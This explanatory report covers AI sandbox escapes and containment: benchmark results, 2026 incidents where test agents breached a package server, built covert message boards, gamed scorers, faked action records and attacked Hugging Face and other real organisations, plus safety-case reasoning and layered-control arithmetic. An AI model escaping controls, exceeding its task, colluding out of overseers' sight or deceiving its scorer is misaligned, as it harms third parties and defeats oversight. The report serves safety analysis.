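Here *b* is the gain from a tenfold increase in the token budget. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 100 million tokens adds log₁₀(40) ≈ 1.6 to the logarithm, so if a tenfold increase added 10 percentage points, the larger budget alone would add about 16. The formula describes the average over many tasks, and a single task may show no success until the budget passes some threshold.

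The rise between the two rounds therefore reflects both better models and larger token budgets. Opus 4.5 would probably have done better with more tokens, because it kept working until the limit in nearly all its failed attempts. But a larger budget may not explain much of Mythos's lead over the other new models, which had the same limit but never succeeded at level 4.

Many first-round attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford a great many and might succeed at a task that the model never completed in testing. A model that fails a task in all five attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 43%, by the statistical method that Marchand and colleagues use. Whether one long attempt works better than several short ones depends on the task. On some tasks, all the successful attempts used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that the agent must do a minimum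 amount of work. On others, the number varied widely, so repeated short attempts may be more efficient.

### Hints about the weakness

In a separate experiment, Marchand and colleagues told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which weakness each container had, to test whether the models had the skill to exploit it. With budgets below 100,000 tokens, the hints helped both models a great deal, so finding the weakness must take up much of the early effort.

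With larger budgets, hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5's. Marchand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 learned useful things about its surroundings by exploring without guidance, and that a hint may have narrowed its search too soon, but they didn't test this explanation. The results indicate that keeping descriptions of known weaknesses out of a model's training data would slow an attack more than prevent it, since a model with a large budget can find many weaknesses by exploring.

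### When agents break their own sandbox

With 100 million tokens, agents sometimes crashed the sandbox while attacking it and could no longer run commands. This happened in all 14 of Mythos's failed attempts and in 47% to 65% of the other new models' failed attempts. In 18 cases, the virtual machine itself stopped responding, usually after an attack on the kernel it shared with the container.

Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because, in a real deployment, it would attract attention and end the agent's ability to act. That is reasonable for estimating how often an agent would escape. But Mythos's failures don't show that any task was beyond its ability, because its sandbox crashed in every run it failed. Crashes also account for much of the levelling off in success rates as token use increased at the harder levels, so the apparent ceiling there may not be real.

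In a monitored sandbox, an agent may not be able to retry as freely as it could in the test. If an attempt crashes the machine, the operator may investigate before the agent can try again.

### Why GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5

GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5, but it succeeded in 27% of attempts, compared with GPT-5's 49%, and never above level 2. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have made it a weaker agent, though they can't check this without OpenAI's training details.

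Their transcripts suggest that reluctance may be another cause. In 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its budget, and about 46% of its attempts contained language typical of refusals, often a request for proof of authorisation. Opus 4.5 never gave up early. A refusal in one message didn't necessarily end GPT-5.2's attempt, so reluctance may explain only part of the difference. If reluctance did lower GPT-5.2's score, the low score partly reflects suppression, and someone who could train or persuade the model not to refuse would recover some of the missing ability.

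### Three causes of sandbox failure

A sandbox can fail because someone misconfigured it, because nobody patched a known flaw, or because it has a flaw its developers don't know about. Each cause requires a different remedy.

**Misconfiguration** includes giving a container privileges that its task doesn't need or leaving a control interface within its reach. Eight of the 18 tasks, including all those at levels 1 and 2, rely on such mistakes. GPT-5 succeeded in 98% of its attempts at these eight tasks, and Opus 4.5 succeeded in 100%. The remedy is careful configuration, which the developer can check by running tests such as SandboxEscapeBench on the actual set-up.

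Even security specialists make such mistakes. While Marchand and colleagues were developing the benchmark, models found four unintended ways out of the sandbox. Two used publicly documented default login details that the researchers had left active in the surrounding virtual machine. The other two used a known flaw, but not the one the researchers had planted. The researchers closed all four routes before the final tests.

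**Known flaws left unpatched** account for the other ten tasks. These flaws have public identifiers dating from 2016 to 2024, so an organisation that keeps its software up to date should be safe from all of them. On these tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 10% of attempts and Opus 4.5 in 13%. With the larger token limit, Mythos succeeded in 74% and the other new models in 38 to 44%. Most of the improvement between the rounds came from known flaws, because the first round's best models could already exploit almost every misconfiguration. Organisations that install security updates slowly now face more risk from capable agents than they did in 2025.

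Marchand and colleagues left undiscovered flaws out of the benchmark because their supply is open-ended and changes over time, which would make scores hard to compare. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* confirms that every successful escape in the first round exploited a weakness that was already public. The institute also keeps a private set of tasks for its own tests, which helps guard against models that have memorised the published ones.

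A developer can't patch a flaw that nobody has found, but can reduce the amount of shared code that could contain one, put one boundary inside another so that a single flaw isn't enough to escape, and watch for signs of an attack. Agents can already find new flaws in some software. Marchand and colleagues cite another benchmark, CyberGym, whose tests on 188 open-source projects led agents to discover 34 previously unknown flaws.

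*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that contestants at a hacking competition in Berlin demonstrated vulnerabilities in the software of three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. An outsider could exploit flaws like these through a web page or project that the agent opens in normal use. Several of the successful attacks relied on flaws that someone had already reported to the agent's developer.

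### How far the results apply to real deployments

Marchand and colleagues warn that their success rates don't measure how likely an agent is to escape a well-defended system. Every container had a planted weakness, whereas a real one may have none that the agent can find. Nobody was monitoring the agents, and they had no need to be stealthy. On the other hand, the agents were fairly simple, with no web search or long-term memory, and more elaborate designs might do better.

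The models also had instructions to escape. Their prompt described them as well-intentioned security researchers with permission to do whatever the challenge required. In a test of its own, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to try to escape a restricted sandbox. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), the model got out, reached the internet and sent a message to a researcher.

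Sandbox escape tests measure what a model can do when it tries, but not how often it would try unprompted. Rashidi cites a study of a milder behaviour, in which agents given realistic prompts took harmless actions outside the scope of their task in up to 17.1% of cases. In 2026, some agents also left their sandboxes without being told to.

### Evidence on other forms of isolation

SandboxEscapeBench excludes attacks on the hypervisor, so its results don't show how often the same models could escape from a virtual machine. All the successful agents stayed inside the outer virtual machine, but they had no instructions to leave it. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of coding agents and found that researchers almost never compare different isolation designs on a shared benchmark. It is therefore hard to say how much protection a developer gains by replacing a container with a lightweight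 virtual machine, although the virtual machine shares less code with the host, which is a good reason to expect some.

Many agent programs rely on a weaker barrier, a denylist of commands that the agent may not run. Rashidi describes a study in which a language model looked for ways around 1,709 denylists from public code repositories, and a program checked whether each bypass worked. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed. Whoever writes a denylist has to anticipate every way of getting the same result as a forbidden command, while a container or virtual machine restricts what any command can reach.

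According to Marchand and colleagues, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which published guidance on containers in February 2024, considers kernel separation generally too weak to be a strong boundary on its own. It recommends hypervisor isolation as a minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove unnecessary network access and other privileges. *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (raesene, 2022) discusses similar guidance from the payment-card industry, which advises companies to consider hypervisor-level isolation or dedicated sandboxes for high-risk programs.

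### Is containment impossible in principle?

Some researchers argue that engineering cannot completely solve the problem. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) bases this claim on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The 1976 undecidability result for access rights rests on the same kind of argument.

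Suppose a checker Harm(*R*, *D*) could always determine whether program *R* will harm people when it runs on input *D*. Take any program *T* with an input *I*, and build a new program called HaltHarm that first runs *T* on *I* and then does something harmful. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if *T* stops, so

Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) is true exactly when *T* stops on *I*

The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

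The proof is sound, but its conclusion about containment depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define the word. They call a system containable only if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act, so the strategy must never block a harmless program. Sandboxes don't meet this standard and don't need to. A sandbox without email access, for example, blocks harmless messages as well as harmful ones. Lampson required only that a confined program be unable to leak data, and he accepted that some programs that work normally would fail under confinement.

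The proof also assumes that the program can carry out a harmful action whenever it reaches that step. Structural controls try to make that action impossible. If nothing the program can do has any effect outside the sandbox, the answer to Harm(*R*, *D*) is "no" for every program, and nobody has to predict what the program will compute. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on this kind of isolation in the proof when they assume that running *T* is harmless because a Turing machine, the idealised computer in the proof, is cut off from the outside world.

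A developer still has to establish that the sandbox blocks every harmful effect. That means checking one hypervisor or kernel with particular settings, whereas the theorem concerns a method that must work for every possible program. Alfonseca and colleagues note that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, and do so for safety-critical uses such as train scheduling.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) develops this distinction between arbitrary and restricted systems. If a program always stops within a fixed number of steps and its input is *L* bits long, a checker could in principle run it on all 2^*L* possible inputs. A neural network that produces one output at a time meets this condition. An agent that runs the network in a loop may not, because the loop could continue forever. Limiting the number of steps, as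 the token limits in SandboxEscapeBench do, guarantees that the agent stops.

Such a check is possible in theory but infeasible for a language model, because an input of only 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values and an agent's context can contain millions of bits. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a filter that checks each output as it appears and replaces unacceptable ones with a safe default. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the rule for what counts as acceptable.

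Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restrictions would defeat the purpose of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human. They expect people to want its help with problems such as epidemics and climate change, which would require broad information about the world and the power to act in it. This is a fair objection to relying on isolation for every use of AI. A developer can block whole classes of action when an agent compiles code on a disconnected machine, because that job requires almost no outside access. But an agent with a browser and an email account needs to affect the outside world, so its developer has to distinguish harmful messages and purchases from useful ones.

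## Sandbox failures in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to leave. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI also disclosed that agents under test had acted against real people or organisations. In most of those cases the agents already had an open internet connection, so they had no barrier to overcome. The July case is the clearest example of agents defeating a control.

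### The test and its boundaries

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task asks the agent to attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, according to its technical report of August 2026. To measure the models' full ability, it ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products.

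The design was meant to keep agents from contacting the outside world or each other. Each agent had its own container, and separate network controls blocked direct connections to the internet. Agents still needed to install software, so they could contact a package server inside OpenAI's network. This server fetched packages from outside and was shared by many runs.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and did not intend to release it. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

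### Two months of warnings

The first signs came during training. On 8 May, an agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began writing their own. The login OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them leave notes, so they didn't need a security flaw to do this.

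By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden access at about that time. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights on the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation and its improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

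On 4 July, the agents' traffic made the server unavailable. Responders then discovered the administrator-level compromise, took the server offline and rebuilt it. They blocked the flaws they knew about and removed the shared login from new runs. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand how much it mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

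The repair lasted less than two days. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached a public website through the rebuilt server, and later that day they set up a new message board. The rebuild had erased the old notes, but the research model had trained during the weeks when the old board was in use. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during one of that model's training runs. Cleaning the server probably left this learned behaviour intact.

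### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, but only a small share found the new board. Within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents that had participated by 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

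Agents used the board to share discoveries and divide up the work. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own task but would give the others information. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group achieved several results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran. Regaining communication thus made the agents more capable at other tasks.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. Because these had already leaked, withholding credentials from the agents offered no protection. The agents combined the credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production workers, which process datasets. They also gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, the agents went from their first commands on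 one worker to control across several clusters in under 13 hours.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its internal systems, where agents had gained administrator control of a cluster. In one step of that separate intrusion, the agents exploited a publicly known kernel flaw. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two investigations concerned the same agents.

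The agents regained both communication and outside access, which the design had withheld. They rebuilt communication by combining ordinary permissions on a shared server, but regaining outside access took a breach. An agent that had taken control of its virtual machine tried to connect to the internet directly, and the network controls blocked it. It then got through by exploiting the package server, whose outside connections the controls did not block.

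The flaw the agents exploited in July was previously unknown, so promptly patching known flaws would not have been enough to prevent the escape. In that respect, the agents overcame a real control through skill. But the control also had weaknesses that didn't depend on a hidden flaw, since many agents shared one server with a route to the outside, and OpenAI restarted the tests after that server had failed. The case is therefore strong evidence that agents can find new ways out of a sandbox, but weaker evidence about sandboxes without such a shared server.

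### Why the agents did it

OpenAI classifies the behaviour as reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend. It says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were trying to pass the test, but conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would examine the record of their actions and reject a flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that data on Hugging Face would help them fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the calculated flags would have passed. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have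 removed the agents' motive for seeking that data.

Much of the pressure came from impossible tasks. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment, but joined in because it might help the group.

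Wijk and colleagues state several limits to their findings. Almost all their evidence dates from 7 to 13 July, and they did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. They could not run the research model themselves. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They caught errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had deceived them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded actions, apparently to test on a small scale a method for deceiving the scorer. OpenAI could also redact the report, although the investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

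The conditions were also unusual. The main model was exceptionally persistent, some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's customers can buy, and the usual safeguards were off. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its production instructions and agent software could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run the company re-examined. OpenAI's own preliminary results therefore suggest that such attacks would be much rarer in ordinary use, though instructions only suppress the behaviour.

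### Networks left open by mistake

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for signs of internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that agents in six of these runs had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to the prompt, the agents were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. The agents did not try to escape, and they broke into the organisations with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

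The three models involved behaved differently when they met signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company whose name matched the fictional target's. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the systems were real, and in none did it stop for that reason. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had considered early on that this might be a real attack, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
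- An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The three incidents show that a false statement about the environment can make a failure worse, because an agent that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to hold back. They are too few to show that newer models are more careful.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't a failure rate for sandboxes. The review doesn't give the number of runs that had a connection open by mistake, and where one was open, no sandbox was restricting the network. Organisations rarely publish even this much about runs in which nothing went wrong, so the known incidents can't show how often containment holds. They also can't show how many failures have gone unnoticed. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April but came to light only in July, and the two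 affected organisations it had reached by then had not detected them.

Meta and Google reported similar cases. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that a Meta model accessed the internet and hacked another company after a misconfiguration in a test run by Irregular. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, the model exploited a flaw in a third-party service and changed the company's internal systems, but Meta said the model had not escaped its sandbox. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during tests in May, guessing passwords in one case and finding published credentials in the other two. Google confirmed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

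Irregular also ran the tests in the Google case, and it said that Meta's incident involved the same test environment problem that Anthropic had described. The incidents at the three developers are therefore not independent evidence that their sandboxes are weak. They are better evidence of how far one contractor's mistake can spread, and of what agents do when a developer wrongly believes the network is closed.

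### AISI's tests with live internet

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times in July using seven models, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and so that the test would reflect what a human attacker can do. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations.

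Mythos 5 took 17 of these out-of-bounds actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious actions, an agent submitted a change containing malicious code to an open-source project, then invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. As at OpenAI, agents in separate runs had found a way to communicate through something they could all access.

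AISI states that this was not a sandbox escape. The agents ran in virtual machines, and none of them tried to break out or to attack AISI's own systems. The virtual machines worked as intended, but the runs are weak evidence of how secure the machines are, because internet access already let the agents reach everything they were looking for. Some task prompts also wrongly led agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules. This can't fully explain the misbehavior, since it also occurred in some runs where agents had the information they needed.

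AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. By then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days. Anthropic later reviewed the incident. According to the Associated Press, the company found Mythos 5 very hard to divert from the attack, even after telling the model that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic said its newer models were less likely to act this way.

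### Disclosures from September to November

OpenAI kept finding more activity as it reviewed its older runs. The Associated Press reports that the company's agents had interacted unexpectedly with several US government websites, and that one had entered an Australian health statistics portal on 18 June. Australia's government said that no personal information had been accessed. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI had notified more than 100 potentially affected organisations by late September. Some agents had bypassed access controls, and some had turned public wiki pages into message boards. Not all of this activity involved an escape, because OpenAI gave some training runs filtered internet access.

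Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* lists a fourth case from Anthropic's evaluations, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 entered another organisation's system and read a user's personal information. Again, someone had connected the model to the internet by mistake.

An October experiment is a closer example of agents defeating a control, although the evidence is second-hand. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, andreyex.ru's Russian summary of a report by the news site BleepingComputer, describes a test by the research company Trajectory Labs. The company told agents to obtain answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark named in the task. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents recognised the substitution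 and returned to the real site. Trajectory Labs said the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times reports that the agent never ran them, so the incident was a warning about the agent's behaviour, but no barrier failed. The newspaper also reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. The count covers many kinds of incident, and it could rise because people use more agents or report more of what they see.

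### How developers changed their isolation

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all outgoing connections from the affected research environment and required every workload there to run inside a small virtual machine. It also cut off access to the package server, which it later removed. Five days later, it stopped all training and use of the research model.

OpenAI's longer-term design requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the wider cluster. Other controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing the supporting services that agents can reach, which addresses the route agents used in July. It has begun using its own models to search for weaknesses in the environment.

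OpenAI has also extended automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and evaluation runs. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But when staff received an alert in June, they identified the cause and let the run continue, so an earlier alert would have helped only if staff had also responded differently.

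Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It planned to monitor evaluations continuously and check its contractors' environments more rigorously. It also suggested that prompts should state clearly which systems are in scope. AISI is adding detailed network controls to its cyber tests and will require staff to justify internet access each time. It is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run, and will check that each task can be solved as intended.

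Outside investigators have not yet confirmed that OpenAI's new isolation works, because Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover it. Any website incidents disclosed by OpenAI in September that happened before the changes don't test it either. Some high-risk workloads can still use a service that supplies stored copies of internet pages, and other research workloads can use it to fetch live pages if approved case by case. In May, agents used the same kind of service to reach Hugging Face and set up their own relay to the wider internet.

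## Layered controls and what a safety argument can claim from them

A developer that relies on several barriers has to show that together they are enough. In safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such an argument doesn't claim that the system is free of risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk.

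*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the safety case method to advanced AI. The developer describes the system and its setting, lists the outcomes to prevent, and argues that the system's parts, alone or together, are unlikely to cause them. The developer concludes with a probability, such as a chance of catastrophe below 0.1% while the system is in use. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that outside experts write an opposing "risk case", because safety cases often omit important dangers and reviewers may not notice the omissions.

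They sort the possible arguments into four types, which they illustrate with a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is like saying the robber is an infant, who couldn't take the diamond even if nobody guarded it. A control argument is like saying the robber is in jail. A trustworthiness argument is like saying the robber doesn't steal, and a deference argument relies on the word of a credible security firm. For AI, the security firm would be another AI system whose judgement is at least as reliable as human experts' judgement.

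A strict inability argument has to hold even if the developer publishes the weights and lifts every restriction. A sandbox can't support such an argument, but pretraining data filtering might, because the knowledge stays missing after release until someone teaches it back. Clymer and colleagues treat isolation and unlearning as grounds for control arguments, which follow the same reasoning as inability arguments but add the premise that the restrictions hold. Both types of argument are meant to show that the system cannot cause the harm, so neither requires knowing what it intends.

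OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers prepare structured safety documents, called safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring during these runs, but not deployment. Developers would test every service a model could access and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run.

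OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines describe good practices, but a safety case in Clymer and colleagues' sense would also have to show that these practices bring the risk below a stated level.

### The inability argument, premise by premise

Suppose a publisher runs an agent that answers readers' questions and wants to show that the agent can't reveal the ending of an unpublished novel. The publisher has kept the manuscript out of the training data, denied the agent access to the server that holds it, and put the agent in a sandbox. The table lists the premises that the publisher's argument would need under Clymer and colleagues' scheme, and the forms of reconstruction that could make each one false.

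| Premise | Forms of reconstruction that attack it |
|---|---|
| The testers have found the strategies that the agent or its users would find | Composition, sandbox escape |
| An agent that fails the test tasks can't carry out those strategies | Looking up, composition |
| The agent fails the test tasks even after fine-tuning on them | Relearning |
| Fine-tuning brings out any ability the agent has | Relearning with better data, working out with more reasoning |
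| The agent remains incapable for as long as it is in use | Teaching back, looking up |
| The restrictions hold (control arguments only) | Sandbox escape, composition |

Fine-tuning during the test is meant to expose suppressed knowledge, such as an ending that the agent learned and then unlearned. A low score without fine-tuning is very weak evidence for the safety argument.

A low score after training is better evidence, but the testers may have trained the model badly. Clymer and colleagues point out that testers might use too few examples, or demonstrate one method when the model could succeed by another. A sufficiently advanced system might resist the training to hide its abilities. Attackers may also have better data than the testers. The result also depends on how much reasoning the test allows. An agent that can't guess the ending in a short answer might work it out from the author's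 earlier books if it could reason for longer.

A model tested without a search tool may be able to look up the missing knowledge in actual use. One of Clymer and colleagues' sample tests checks whether a model scores above 50% on a set of questions. A model without the relevant knowledge would fail, but an agent with a search tool could find a leaked summary on a readers' forum. Someone with the weights can also attack several premises of the safety argument at once, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they combined fine-tuning with a passage that contained the answer.

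A test that examines each tool separately can miss what an agent could do by combining tools, for example if it may both read the printer's proofs and send email. A sandbox escape makes the premise about restrictions false. If the agent escapes through a flaw that nobody knew about, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, the testers also missed a strategy.

Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety to allow for such gaps. Testers try easier versions of the task, and the safety argument is stronger if the agent fails those too. For example, an agent that can't name the novel's main characters is probably far from knowing the ending.

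For some dangers, this margin has disappeared. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues listed an AI system gaining unauthorised access to its developer's servers as one harmful strategy, and wrote that the systems of the time seemed "utterly incapable" of causing unacceptable outcomes. In July 2026, agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's internal clusters. A developer of similar models can no longer use a strict inability argument for that danger and must instead argue that its restrictions hold.

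Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers can't rule out that it could cause a catastrophe or deliberately underperform in tests. The model might lack the dangerous ability, but a safety case can't assume that it does.

### The arithmetic of layers

Developers usually answer doubts about a single barrier by adding more. If three layers fail independently, each in 5% of attempts, the chance that all three fail in the same attempt is

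0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

This is 0.0125%, or one attempt in 8,000. But the multiplication is valid only if one layer's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail.

Suppose a common cause defeats all three layers in 1% of attempts, and otherwise they fail independently as before. The chance of getting through becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101

or about 1%, roughly 80 times worse. Almost all the remaining risk now comes from the common cause. Halving each layer's own failure rate would make the independent part eight times smaller but reduce the total only from 1.012% to 1.002%. A fourth layer with the same weakness would help just as little. By contrast, a fourth layer that the common cause doesn't affect would cut the total to about 0.05%, even if it also failed 5% of the time.

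Clymer and colleagues make the same point with car brakes. A cable that rarely snaps may survive every test but fail in some of the cars sold, so designers fit separate brakes to each wheel. This works as long as nothing disables all the brakes at once.

### Which layers share a cause

Safeguards in a model's weights are unlikely to work as independent layers, because a little fine-tuning can defeat refusal training, circuit breaking and most unlearning methods. A developer that applies all three and multiplies their failure rates will greatly underestimate the risk from someone who has the weights.

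Containers on the same host share a kernel, so one kernel flaw may defeat several of them. Shared services can also connect barriers that look separate, as OpenAI's package server did in July. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it has designed its network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service doesn't by itself open a route to the internet.

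Data filtering happens before training and network isolation applies to the machine where the model runs, but a failure of isolation can undermine the filtering, because an agent that reaches the internet can look up the text that the filter removed. The two controls are independent only when the attack doesn't involve a network connection.

Monitoring often uses a second AI model, which may have the same faults as the agent it watches. Clymer and colleagues list ways an agent and its monitors could fail together. Similar training data may lead them to make the same mistakes, one jailbreak may affect them all, or the agent may find a strategy that deceives every monitor. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models, so that its safeguards improve along with its models. But if the defending and attacking models come from the same family,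 they could have the same blind spots.

People can also be a common cause of failure, because the same staff may configure the sandbox, the network and the monitor on the same mistaken assumption. When one contractor's test environment had an open internet connection in 2026, the mistake affected several developers.

### Repeated attempts

Even without a common cause, a small chance of failure adds up. If each attempt has probability *p* of getting through, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

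1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At *p* = 0.0125%, 10,000 attempts give a 71% chance of success. With the common cause, about 123 attempts give the same chance. Ten thousand attempts is not extreme, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments. Persistence also matters. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped at a sandbox restriction, but a newer one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox.

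Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overstate the danger, but agents that learn from failures or share discoveries succeed more often than it predicts.

The result also depends on whether the common cause varies between attempts or between deployments. If it has a separate 1% chance of occurring in each attempt, an agent has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If instead 1% of deployments have a permanent flaw and the rest have none, the chance over 100 attempts in one deployment is about 2%. However, a flaw in widely used software would simultaneously expose every deployment that runs it.

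These figures limit what a developer can show by testing. Suppose a safety case requires the chance of any breach in 10,000 independent attempts to be below 0.1%. Each attempt must then have less than about a one in ten million chance of causing a breach. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, the developer would need about 30 million attempts without a breach. The safety case would therefore also have to explain why the layers fail independently, or why an agent can't make so many attempts. A breach need not lead to a catastrophe, so the developer could also argue that later safeguards would limit the harm.

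### Comparison with alignment, monitoring and deterrence

Alignment means shaping a system's goals so that it doesn't try to cause harm. Monitoring means watching its actions or reasoning and intervening when necessary. Deterrence means discouraging an action by threatening a penalty, such as closing a user's account or prosecuting them.

| Safeguard | Does it depend on the system's intentions? | Does it weaken as competence grows? | Does failure show? |
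|---|---|---|---|
| Structural controls | No | Yes, where skill can replace what is missing or defeat the barrier | Often for access, if someone checks the logs, but rarely for knowledge |
| Alignment | Yes | Not necessarily, but it becomes harder to verify | Not if the system behaves well until it expects to succeed |
| Monitoring | No, though a system that hides its actions is harder to monitor | Usually | A missed action raises no alert |
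| Deterrence | Yes, because the penalty must matter to the actor | Yes, as avoiding detection becomes easier | Only if someone discovers the harm and traces it |

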